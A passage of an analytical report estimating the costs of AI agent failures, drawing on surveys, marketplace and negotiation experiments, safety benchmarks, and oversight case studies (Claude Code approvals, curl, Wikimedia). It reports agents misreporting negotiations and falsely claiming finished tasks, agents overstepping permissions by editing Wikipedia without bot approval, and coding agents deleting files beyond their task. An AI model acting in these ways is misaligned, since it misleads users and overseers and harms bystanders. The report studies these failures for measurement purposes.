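The 57.1% may come from the research behind *71% of Billion-Dollar Firms Face Agent Identity Threats*, an April 2026 report on companies of that size. PYMNTS produced it with Trulioo, which sells identity checks. The report deals with identity fraud, such as deepfakes and forged documents.

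An earlier survey by the same pair does give a money figure. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Hidden Costs of ‘Good Enough’* (2025) surveyed 350 companies in August and September 2025 and found that they lost an average of 3.1% of revenue through gaps in their identity checks. PYMNTS's *The Internet’s Worst Visitors Are Getting Better at Their Jobs* converts this to about $95bn a year. That figure is sound only if PYMNTS gave larger companies more weight, because a simple average of percentages can mislead when companies differ in size. If a company with $10bn in revenue loses 1% and a company with $1bn loses 10%, each loses $100m. Their average loss is 5.5%, but 5.5% of their combined revenue is $605m, three times the real total.

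The Paypers' *Darwinium research exposes fraud blind spots as agentic commerce grows* reports an average loss of $4.5m a year to AI-enabled fraud among the organisations Darwinium surveyed, although 52% of them could not track or label fraud that involved AI. Some of that average must be guesswork, unless Darwinium excluded those organisations from it.

The surveys compare as follows. The medians are bounds worked out from the published percentages.

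| Survey and sponsor | Who answered | What they were asked about | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, 2025 | 975 executives, organisations above $1bn revenue | Losses from "AI-related risks" | $4.4m | Above $1m |
| WitnessAI, July 2026 | 300 decision-makers, 1,000 or more employees | Cost of AI-related security incidents | 43% at $2m or more | Below $2m |
| EY and Oxford Economics, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | Agent problems and near misses | No amounts | No amounts |
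| PYMNTS, November 2026 | Companies with at least $1bn revenue | "Incidents or losses" with malicious bots and AI agents | 57.1% said yes | No amounts |

### What an operator's answer leaves out

Most of these surveys cover companies that run AI for their own staff or customers, so the respondents are operators and sometimes also users. They can report only the losses that appear in their own accounts.

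In the earlier example of the scheduling agent, the operator would report its net loss of $150,000, and the survey would miss the other $120,000 that the failure cost users, their clients and the developer.

If the operator had given no credits and received none, it would have reported only the $40,000 it spent on recovery. The failure would then look less than a third as expensive, although it did the same damage. Company surveys can therefore make operators that compensate their users look more accident-prone than those that don't. If a new law made operators repay their users, the average loss in these surveys would rise even if agents failed no more often.

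Company surveys tend to record harm to people outside the company as an event, without recording who was harmed. In a March 2026 poll by EY (2026), 45% of US technology executives reported a "confirmed or suspected" leak of sensitive data in the past year. Like the counts in incident databases, this figure doesn't reflect how many people were harmed. It also gives a suspected leak that never happened the same weight as a real one.

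The choice of respondents also leaves out smaller firms. EY's 2025 survey sampled only companies with revenue above $1bn, so PocketOS and its car-rental customers could not have appeared in it unless they were that large. Surveys of companies that other people's agents visit, such as Darwinium's, come closer to measuring harm to bystanders, but they reach only those large enough to have a fraud department.

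### Asking households instead

Surveys of victims record information that company accounts leave out. The Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey asked victims of identity theft how much the thief had obtained and how much they themselves had lost. Florêncio and Herley report median answers of $500 and $0, respectively. Banks and shops had presumably absorbed the money in most cases, so the typical victim bore the loss only at first. Florêncio and Herley point out that the estimated total nevertheless seems to be based on what victims believed the thief had taken, which they could not know directly.

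The median victim still spent 4 hours putting things right, a tenth of victims spent at least 55 hours, and one in twenty spent at least 130. At $30 an hour, 4 hours are worth $120 and 130 hours are worth $3,900. A bank's accounts would show the refund but none of these hours. Hours also have a heavy tail, so a few large answers can distort their average, as they can with dollars.

Markus Riek and Rainer Böhme's study of consumer cybercrime also counted time, and added what people spent on protecting themselves. That covers direct losses and part of the cost of defence in one questionnaire. A similar survey about agents could ask:

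- Over the past 12 months, did software carry out tasks for you, such as buying, booking, sending messages or deleting files, and roughly how many?
- Did it do anything that you had not intended and that cost you money, time or data?
- How much did you lose before any refund, how much did you get back, and who paid you?
- How many hours did you spend on repairs?
- What did you spend, in money and in time, on preventing such mistakes?
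- Did a company lose or change a booking, order, payment or record of yours, whatever the reason?

The last question, for bystanders, is about the loss and not its cause, because most bystanders, like the PocketOS renters, would not know that an agent was involved. Researchers would have to follow up a sample of the answers by asking the companies concerned what had gone wrong. Many companies would refuse to answer or not know, so the result would be a range, but it would be the first direct evidence of how many such losses involve agents.

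It would also be difficult to find enough users with a loss. A consumer survey that EY published in March 2026 found that 16% of people worldwide had recently used AI systems that act without human intervention, according to Georgia CEO's *EY Survey* (2026). A random survey of 5,000 people would reach about 800 such users. If we assume that 5% of them had suffered a failure in the past year, the survey would find 40 victims. If losses were as concentrated as American wealth, two of the 40 would account for about half the total.

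False reports of harm could easily outnumber real ones. If 1% of the 5,000 respondents misread the question or made something up, they would add about 50 false victims to the 40 real ones. Checking details, such as the name of the agent and the date of the refund, would remove some of the false reports. Surveying places where more people use agents would also help. EY (2026) puts the share of people who use them at 24% in the group of markets that have adopted AI fastest, where the same sample would contain about 60 real victims.

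### What surveys can measure well

The critique applies mainly to amounts. When a survey asks only whether something happened, every answer counts the same, so no single respondent can change the result as much as one can change a mean loss. Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, describes an EY survey of 202 US executives, 91% of whom said their companies were piloting or deploying agents. Of those roughly 184 companies, 36% reported an AI incident with material negative effects. If they were a random sample of such companies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 43%, and one false yes would add about half a percentage point. The 36% still depends on what each executive considers material, and it covers AI in general, not only agents.

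Florêncio and Herley also describe how surveys can overestimate the frequency of a problem. Victims may be more willing than others to respond. If they are five times as likely to respond and the problem is rare, it will appear about five times as common as it is. A general survey on work or shopping with a few questions about agents would attract fewer people with a grievance than one advertised as being about AI failures.

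For amounts, researchers can report a median, check the largest answers, or use a trimmed mean, which leaves out a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers. Suppose 20 victims report their losses: nine report $50, six report $200, three report $1,000, one reports $5,000 and one reports $50,000. The researchers call the person who reported the largest loss and learn that it was really $500. The trimmed mean below leaves out the highest and the lowest answer.

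| | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as given | $2,983 | $533 | $200 |
| After the telephone call | $508 | $283 | $200 |

The correction cuts the mean by 83% and the trimmed mean by 47%, but does not change the median. If the $50,000 had been real, however, it would have been 84% of everything these people lost, and the trimmed mean would have excluded it. Multiplying the median by the number of victims does not give the total loss either. The median describes a typical loss, which may be all that a user deciding whether to trust an agent needs, but an estimate of society's loss has to include the rare disasters. Checking large answers is therefore the most valuable of the three methods, and one telephone call costs little compared with a survey of thousands.

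As well as 3,824 ordinary households, the US Survey of Consumer Finances included 438 from two much wealthier groups, so that its estimates of large fortunes did not depend on a handful of people. A survey of agent losses could do the same with organisations whose agents can do the most damage. In EY's December 2026 survey, agents could start financial transactions at 21% of organisations and sign and carry out contracts at 19%. Interviewing extra organisations from those groups, and asking to see the repair bills and refunds behind the largest answers, would cost more per answer, but those answers would probably account for most of the total losses.

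## Controlled experiments: losses that users may not notice

People can report a loss in a survey only if they know about it. A user will usually find out that an agent deleted a database, but probably won't notice that it paid $24 for an item available for $19. In an experiment, researchers can measure a loss whether or not the user notices it, by comparing the agent's result with a best outcome they already know or with another agent's result on the same task. A user who doesn't know about a loss also won't ask for a refund, so the loss almost always stays with the person who first bore it.

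### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closest to a real market, because people traded their own belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's chat system for a week without consulting anyone.

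Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The agents made 782 deals in all. The employees exchanged goods for only one run, which had 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices as both buyer and seller. For the same item, an Opus agent received $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The median price was only $12, so these gaps are sizeable. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic warns that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

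The employees didn't seem to notice the difference. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, they gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had produced which results, 17 of them ranked their Opus run higher and 11 their Haiku run.

This is weaker evidence than the price gap. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus run could be from about 40% to 80%. People may also rank a bundle of goods by how much they like the goods, and ignore a few dollars' difference in price. Nobody lost money to a weaker agent, because the run whose trades Anthropic carried out used only Opus, and people might look harder at prices they had to pay. On the other hand, the employees saw the results of all four runs side by side, while a real customer would see only one.

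It is debatable whether a poor price counts as an agent failure. An agent that breaks its user's spending limit has clearly done something the user didn't intend, but one that sells a bike cheaply, though above the owner's minimum, has followed its instructions and done the job badly. It is probably best to report such losses separately, as with losses from prompt injection.

### A bad price and a wasted sale

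A bad price moves money from one person to another, while a failed or needless trade destroys value. Suppose the owner of a desk would part with it for anything above $40, and a buyer would pay up to $100 for it. Their agents negotiate:

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $70 | $30 | $30 | $60 |
| Sale at $45, because the seller's agent is weak | $5 | $55 | $60 |
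| No sale, because the agents fail to agree | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sale at $70 to a buyer who already has a desk and values a second at $10 | $30 | −$60 | −$30 |

Selling at $45 instead of $70 shifts $25 from the seller to the buyer, so the price difference counts as a transfer in a cost account. The failed sale costs the two of them $60. In the needless sale, the buyer loses $60 but the seller gains only $30. The other $30 is a net loss, because the desk has gone to someone who wants it less than the seller does.

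Project Deal produced both kinds of loss. The price gaps were transfers between colleagues, but one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which may well have destroyed value. People with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Some of the deals Haiku agents missed would have created value, but a buyer who failed to get one person's lamp may have bought somebody else's. The loss to the whole market was therefore probably smaller than the gap between the two groups suggests.

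Total value can even rise while users' gains fall. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates experts who know more than their customers about the service the customers need. When self-interested experts dealt with customers over 16 rounds, total welfare was substantially higher than in one-off dealings, but customers ended up with less than the $102 they would have had by staying out of the market.

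### Simulated markets

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents for customers looked for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with five runs per condition. They scored each purchase by the customer's gain:

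U = V × F − P

V is how much the customer values having the request met, and P is the price. F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items.

Suppose the average price of a meal is $10, so V is $20. A suitable meal at $10 leaves the customer $10 better off. A suitable meal at $14 leaves the customer $6 better off, and the other $4 goes to the restaurant. A $10 meal at a restaurant without the outdoor seating that the customer wanted scores −$10. The restaurant receives the same $10 as in the first case, so the whole $20 difference is destroyed value. This scoring is harsh, because the customer still gets some value from eating indoors.

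GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the market gave agents the three best matches, but agents that had to search for themselves did worse with longer lists of results. In the restaurant market, moving from three search results to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that one cause is that agents tend to accept early offers. In a separate test, agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time. The totals combine losses from high prices and unsuitable purchases, so they don't show how much of the 44% went to restaurants and how much went to no one.

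The customers were only written descriptions, so the experiment couldn't test whether anyone would notice a loss. A real customer would notice the missing outdoor tables on arrival, but would have no reason to suspect that a cheaper offer arrived a minute after the agent paid.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2025) studied negotiation between agents of unequal strength. It paired nine models in every combination of buyer and seller, across 50 real products and five budgets, for a total of 20,250 simulated negotiations. When the strong model DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. Weaker buyers, such as GPT-3.5, paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did. Weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less.

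The figures for sellers are percentages of the sale price, so the percentage loss in profit is larger. If an item costs a shop $80 and sells for $100, a 14% price cut reduces the shop's profit from $20 to $6. The averages come from only 39 negotiations that all the compared pairings completed. The average payment was about $1.4m, so the houses in the sample must affect the averages far more than the phones do.

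Some agents also broke their users' limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, did worst, with an over-budget rate of 11.8% as a buyer and a below-cost rate of 7.9% as a seller, compared with 2.2% and 0.7% for GPT-4.1. Zhu and colleagues deliberately included budgets below the seller's cost, where the right decision was to walk away, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary shopping. No buyer exceeded a budget set at or above the retail price, but with generous budgets several models sometimes paid more than retail, often after telling the seller how much they could spend.

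Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* repeats the exercise with newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It measures the share of the available gain that a buyer's agent secures. A score of 0 means the agent paid the user's highest acceptable price, and 1 means it paid the seller's lowest. The agents nearly always closed a deal, but every model scored at or near 0.

The two results use different measures, so this one is not necessarily much worse than overpaying by 2%. If a user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $80, an agent that pays $99 has secured only 5% of the available gain, but it has overpaid by only about 2% compared with a price of $97. The test also favours sellers, who always open with a price above the buyer's maximum. In about 90% of the market tasks, the newer models followed a sensible procedure and still got a bad deal, so carelessness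 doesn't explain most of their poor results.

Paying for a more capable model may not prevent these losses. In the simulated supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the seller gained $2,823 when GPT-5.2 was the buyer and $1,699 when the buyer was the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.2 struck more even-handed deals, while GPT-4o-mini bargained harder but closed deals less reliably.

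### Shops that favour some products

Most online shops have their own reasons to prefer that customers buy one product over another. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 52 shopping tasks in nine imitation marketplaces, where each task had exactly one best product for the user. It ran every task with the products presented neutrally and again with common sales practices, such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late, keeping the products and prices the same. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales practices.

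Real shops would probably do less damage, because the researchers switched on eight sales practices at once. But sponsored listings alone cut the success rate of one recent model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 100% to 63%. More reasoning helped on small catalogues, but with more than 2,000 products and all eight practices, the model missed the best product in all 50 runs, even at high reasoning effort. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought a laptop that met the user's stated requirements, so the user would have had no sign that a better one existed.

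*CAVEAT* counts how often an agent buys the best product, so missing the best laptop by $1 counts the same as missing it by $200. The researchers also tried an agent that fixed the user's criteria in writing and could check its search before paying. It found the best product in 80% of runs on the large catalogue, but this kind of agent took about 2.6 times as long as the ordinary one, and the extra computing time is a defence cost.

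A person shopping alone would not read 88 pages either, and few of these experiments compare agents with people doing the same task. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) makes this comparison and reports that its agents were often three to ten or more times as sensitive as people to ratings, prices and persuasive messages. This suggests that agents are easier to steer than their users, though newer models may differ.

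*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice being steered. Its 2,012 participants chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot that promoted certain titles. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants picked one 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% of the time with the chatbot, and the vast majority detected no promotion. The experiment shows how easily people miss commercial influence, though the steering was not an agent failure, because the operator of such a chatbot wants it to promote the books.

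They may not have lost much by it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the experiment also offered participants a choice between their book and $1. That measure did not decline significantly among people who had used the chatbot. Sponsorship was random, so the promoted books were presumably no worse than the rest. Steering causes a larger loss when a shop promotes the products with the highest margins.

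### When the agent's report is wrong

Users often know about a deal only from what the agent tells them. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes 11,200 simulated negotiations using eight models, with and without a simulated user the agent could consult. When there was a user, agents misreported the negotiation to them in about 13% of runs, for example by overstating the other side's offer. The rate ranged from 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal.

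The same experiment suggests that studies of agents working alone may exaggerate losses. Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7% more on average. But the gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", as many busy people probably would.

Mistaken reports are also common outside negotiation. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models everyday tasks in simulated apps, then added complications such as a payment that failed without any indication of whether the money had gone through. With the complications, the share of runs in which the agent claimed success on an unfinished task, or claimed an action it had never taken, rose from 27.4% to 61.4%. The researchers added several complications at once, so the higher figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use. A user who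 believes such a report may not discover that they have no ticket until they reach the airport, when a replacement costs much more.

### Exposed secrets and damaged files

An agent can score well on a user's task while harming somebody else. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a test from the data company Scale AI, contains 110 ordinary office requests that an agent could complete in a harmful way. In one, a manager asks the agent to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance. The agent can book it correctly and still reveal the reason on a calendar that the whole company can read. The employee is a bystander unless she has agreed to the agent's use.

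Each model tried every task five times. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all five attempts were safe. The middle columns cover only tasks in which the request itself was compatible with the safety rule.

| Model | Messages, tickets and calendars (61 tasks) | Files (28 tasks) | All 110 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.6% | 96.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.2% | 60.7% | 37.3% |
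| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.7% | 39.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.9% | 21.4% | 9.1% |

All four models were safer when working with files than when communicating. This matters for bystanders because a user is likely to notice a damaged file eventually, while a careless message may hurt a colleague or customer without affecting the user. The benchmark doesn't split its results by victim, so this is only a likely interpretation.

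These percentages are not failure rates either, because they count tasks with at least one unsafe attempt. GPT-6 Astra had at least one on 30 of the 110 tasks, so between 5% and 27% of its 550 attempts were unsafe, depending on how often it repeated the mistake. The tasks were also unusually difficult. The researchers started with requests that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on in two runs out of three, and used AI to write variations on them. GPT-5.6 Sol also graded the results, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 90% of the cases they checked.

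*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) collects 150 cases of harm by coding agents. About 51% involved deleting, wiping or truncating files, 58% involved going beyond the material the task concerned, and many involved both. The researchers chose these cases because they were harmful, so the percentages describe the kinds of damage and not how often it happens. Neither benchmark estimates the size of the loss, which for a deleted log could be anything from nothing to a week's work.

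### Complaints, switching and real purchases

Most of these experiments involve no real money, and Project Deal's goods were mostly cheap. People watch an agent more closely when it is buying a car than ping-pong balls, so percentage losses may well be smaller on large purchases. But even a 2% loss on a $30,000 car is $600, far more than anyone could have lost on a typical item in Project Deal.

Real customers can also return goods, complain or switch to another agent, and losing customers gives an operator a reason to improve. This pressure works best on losses that customers can see. They will complain about receiving a second snowboard but not about overpaying by $2.45. Competition could therefore remove many obvious failures but leave most of the bad prices. Consumer groups and reviewers could help by testing agents on the same purchases and publishing the results.

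Operators could measure the loss on real purchases. For a random sample of orders, an operator could have a second agent search the same shops at the same time, without buying anything, and record the cheapest offer that met the user's request. If the second agent found the same product for $40 less in 100 of 1,000 orders, the first agent's users would have overpaid by at least $4,000, or an average of $4 an order. This method would be harder to use when agents haggle, because the seller would have to negotiate twice, and it would not measure harm to bystanders.

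## Spending on checking and protection

Checking an agent's work takes time and money even when the agent makes no mistakes. In cybercrime, spending on protection often exceeded the criminals' takings, most famously with spam. Nobody seems to have published a total for agents, but there are partial figures for operators, users and bystanders, mostly in hours rather than dollars.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that giving an agent more freedom shifts the work of checking it rather than removing it. Somebody still has to set the agent's permissions before a task, keep records during it, check and repair the result afterwards, and preserve evidence in case of a dispute. A firm's budget may show the price of monitoring software but not the time that many people spend on these tasks during their ordinary working days.

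### What operators pay for

WitnessAI's *The Hidden Cost of Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that 49% of organisations using or piloting agents monitor them continuously. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, which would roughly double an operator's bill. Some checks are much cheaper, such as Anthropic's automatic check on its coding agent, described below, which uses little extra computing per action.

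Testing agents thoroughly in advance would reduce the need for monitoring, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most firms can't afford to test long sequences of actions. That leaves people to supervise the agents as they run.

Many firms keep agents away from important tasks. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 39% restricted agents to supervised uses or noncore processes (Fortune, 2025). Such a restriction may not appear in any budget, but the firm gives up whatever the agents would have saved on other tasks. The cost table lists this as an indirect loss, the extra cost of work done by hand, so it shouldn't also be listed as a defence cost.

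### Approving actions one at a time

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides the best evidence on human approval. Users used to have to approve or reject many of Claude Code's actions, which could mean dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. They approved 97% of requests. If a programmer answers 100 requests a day and spends five seconds on each, this takes about 33 hours over 240 working days and costs about $2,000 at $60 an hour.

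This time seems to provide little protection. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer, and Anthropic was making the case for a change to its own product. But the gap between the testers and the automatic check is too wide for these problems to explain all of it.

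In August 2026 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default on most of its plans and stopped charging users on those plans for the extra computing. Part of the burden of protection therefore moved from users, who had spent time on it, to the operator, which pays for the computing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. People may review these changes better than they answer routine requests, since users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

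A better display can reduce the cost of checking without making it more effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking the record of what an agent did on a computer. With the usual list of steps, they missed small errors that mattered. With a new display, they found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A firm that adopted it would save staff time but probably have about the same losses.

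It is uncertain how far such results apply to long tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the evidence it uses on human oversight predates agents that work for long periods, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments use artificial checking tasks.

### Users who check and colleagues who repair

Surveys of workers give larger numbers, but they cover all kinds of AI. Glean's *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week* (2026) surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who mainly use computers in the United States, Britain and Australia. They reported spending 6.4 hours a week on what Glean calls "botsitting", or 37% of the time they spent with AI.

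Those 6.4 hours include supervising the output, which is a defence cost, and cleaning up bad output, which is closer to a direct loss. They also include supplying the AI with background information and switching between tools, which are ordinary parts of using software. Glean doesn't split the hours among these tasks in its announcement, so checking could account for well under half of the total. The workers estimated their own hours, and Glean has a reason to emphasise this burden because it sells software that supplies AI tools with a company's information.

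Follow-up work is common, though the amount is uncertain. In a January 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI in their daily work, reported by HR Dive, only 4% said they rarely did follow-up work. About a third said AI sometimes created extra work by requiring fixes or repetition.

Users who skip the checking can leave it to their colleagues. In Glean's survey, 69% of AI users admitted to delivering AI-generated work that they had not verified, did not fully understand or could not confidently stand behind. The coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab studied the people who receive "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance.

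BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% of 1,150 US desk workers had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients lost an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes to each incident. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or about $9m a year for an organisation of 10,000 people.

That $9m is the total time spent on bad AI work, not the extra time that AI caused, because people also sent each other poor work before AI. One of the researchers, Alex Liebscher, told AB magazine that each incident took only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had not used AI. This changes the result considerably:

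| What the calculation counts | Yearly cost for 10,000 employees |
|---|---|
| $186 a month for every employee (a misreading) | $22.3m |
| $186 a month for the 40% affected | $8.9m |
| Only the extra 20 minutes per incident, for the 40% affected | $1.5m |

The last figure assumes that people would have sent the same number of poor documents without AI. If AI lets them produce many more, the extra cost is higher.

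According to Fortune (2025), just under half of workslop passes between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents received it from people who report to them and 16% from managers or others above them. If the recipients fix it in paid hours, their employer bears the cost. An employee who stays late without pay to fix it loses their own time, and a client who receives the document is a bystander. Most workslop is probably not agent failure, because a person chose to send it on. The calculation would apply more directly to agents that write and send reports by themselves.

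### The burden on curl

Some bystanders spend only a few minutes protecting themselves, such as by changing a token after the Hugging Face break-in, while others spend years filtering unwanted traffic. The curl project has kept one of the best public records of this burden. Its program transfers data over the internet and has perhaps 30 billion installations, on devices ranging from phones to cars.

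In September 2025, curl received three or four reports of possible security flaws a week, its founder wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Each took from hours to several days to assess, usually by several members of a seven-person team. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one a day, and in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) he described spending almost all his days on them. His weekly report of 24 October 2026 mentions about ten a day.

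Stenberg used to complain about reports that AI had made up, and curl closed its bug bounty, the programme that paid people for finding flaws. But he wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that such reports had practically disappeared since the spring. People had used AI for all of the hundreds of recent reports, which were typically accurate but much too long. Most of the work these reports create does not result from agent failures, because the senders wanted to find flaws in curl and found them.

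All of curl's key maintainers were overloaded by October, according to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026), and the project began handling less serious reports in public so that outsiders could help. After a steep rise in code proposals made with AI, it also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time. The limit applies to everyone, so people who write their code by hand share the burden of filtering AI-made proposals.

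*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) shows how to separate useful reports from wasted effort. In November, an Anthropic service sent the curl project 45 vulnerability reports. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

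If each of the 45 reports took four hours to assess, the total would be 180 hours, and the four useless reports would take up 16 of them, or 9%. If the maintainers also spent one of the four hours on each ordinary bug ruling out a security risk that the report had wrongly claimed, the wasted time would be 52 hours, or 29%. Stenberg adds that users had never run into many of the bugs, so fixing them may be worth less than fixing the problems users report. However, curl had asked to join the scheme, so it was not a bystander to this service.

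### Crawlers and stray agents at Wikimedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, has to serve automated visitors on a far larger scale. In a post republished by The Signpost (2025), the foundation attributes growing demand for its images and videos largely to programs that collect material for AI models. The bandwidth used by these programs and other visitors rose by 50% from January 2024, according to the foundation's slides.

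Bots account for about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic, so a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's. Copies stored near readers can serve most human requests, but bots often request rarely read pages, which the main data centres have to supply. Many open-source projects have the same problem, and Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that suing, as some companies do, isn't practical for them.

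Much of this traffic does what its senders intend. If a company sends a program to copy Wikipedia's images and the program copies them, nothing has failed, even if Wikimedia pays for the traffic. That cost is an externality, but it doesn't belong in an account of agent failures. Badly written crawlers are harder to classify. In a 2024 statement quoted by Willison, Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, complained that AI crawlers were pulling content "seemingly without basic checks". The crawlers' owners wanted the content but may not have wanted to download it repeatedly.

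Wikimedia has also described traffic that looks much more like agent failure. In October 2026 it reported that OpenAI's agents had tried to edit Wikipedia without the approval that bots need and to misuse a note-taking tool to fetch data from other sites (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) adds that the agents sent millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The agents may have contributed to an outage in May during which half of outside queries timed out. Wikimedia's staff then had to work out who was responsible.

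The agents made up a small share of the traffic. Wikimedia serves about 25 billion page views a month, so even 10 million extra ones would add only 0.04%. The agents could account for a much larger share of the cost, because a database query can take far more computing than a page view, and skilled staff had to trace the source. Wikimedia could estimate the cost of this failure fairly well from staff hours and server records, but using its whole budget for dealing with bots would give a figure many times too high.

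### Dividing the cost of one safeguard

Wikimedia's filters stop both badly behaved agents and ordinary crawlers. Inside a firm, one monitoring system may catch criminals, careless employees and faulty agents, so researchers have to decide how much of its cost to assign to each.

Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a year on monitoring and backups, up from $70,000 before it used agents. In a typical year it still loses $250,000 to crime, $150,000 to employees' mistakes and $100,000 to agent failures. Three ways to divide the $100,000 give very different results:

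| Method | Crime | Employees' mistakes | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to one cause (here, agents) | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |
| In proportion to losses | $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| Only the extra spending since agents arrived | $70,000 for both together | | $30,000 |

Attributing the full cost of a $100,000 system to one cause is simple, but researchers studying crime, human error and agents could each count that full amount, and their reports would total $300,000.

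Dividing the cost in proportion to losses avoids this, but gives odd results when a safeguard works well. If better monitoring halved the firm's losses from agents to $50,000, the agents' share of the cost would fall from $20,000 to about $11,000, even though the monitoring was now doing more to control the agents. Using the losses the safeguard prevents would make more sense, but those are much harder to observe.

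Counting only the extra spending is the best way to measure what agents have added to the firm's costs. It can overstate the increase, because the firm might have spent more anyway as it grew or as criminals became more active. Comparing the firm with similar firms that don't use agents would help correct for this. The result also depends on which threat came first, and a new firm that has used agents from the start has no earlier budget to subtract. For a cost account, the extra spending is probably the best main estimate, with the proportional share reported alongside it as a check.

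### Waste or prevention

A firm that spends heavily on checks and loses little may be wasting money or may have avoided a disaster. Two invented firms could have identical accounts:

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on checks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Losses that still happen | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Losses without the checks | $400,000 | $30,000 |
| Net result of the checks | $290,000 saved | $80,000 wasted |

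Only the first two rows appear in the firms' records. To estimate the third, a firm needs to know how often its agents attempt something harmful, how much each attempt would cost if it succeeded, and how many attempts the checks stop. Firms can measure the last of these by planting errors that can't do any harm, as Anthropic's experiment did with dangerous commands. A high approval rate can't measure it, since users who approve 97% of requests might do so because nearly all are safe or because they have stopped reading.

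Records of blocked actions help only if somebody later judges what would have happened without the block. At the payroll company Gusto, the automatic check had blocked at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the check is useful, but some of the blocked actions may have been harmless. A reviewer could sort a sample of them the way curl's maintainers sorted the 45 reports.

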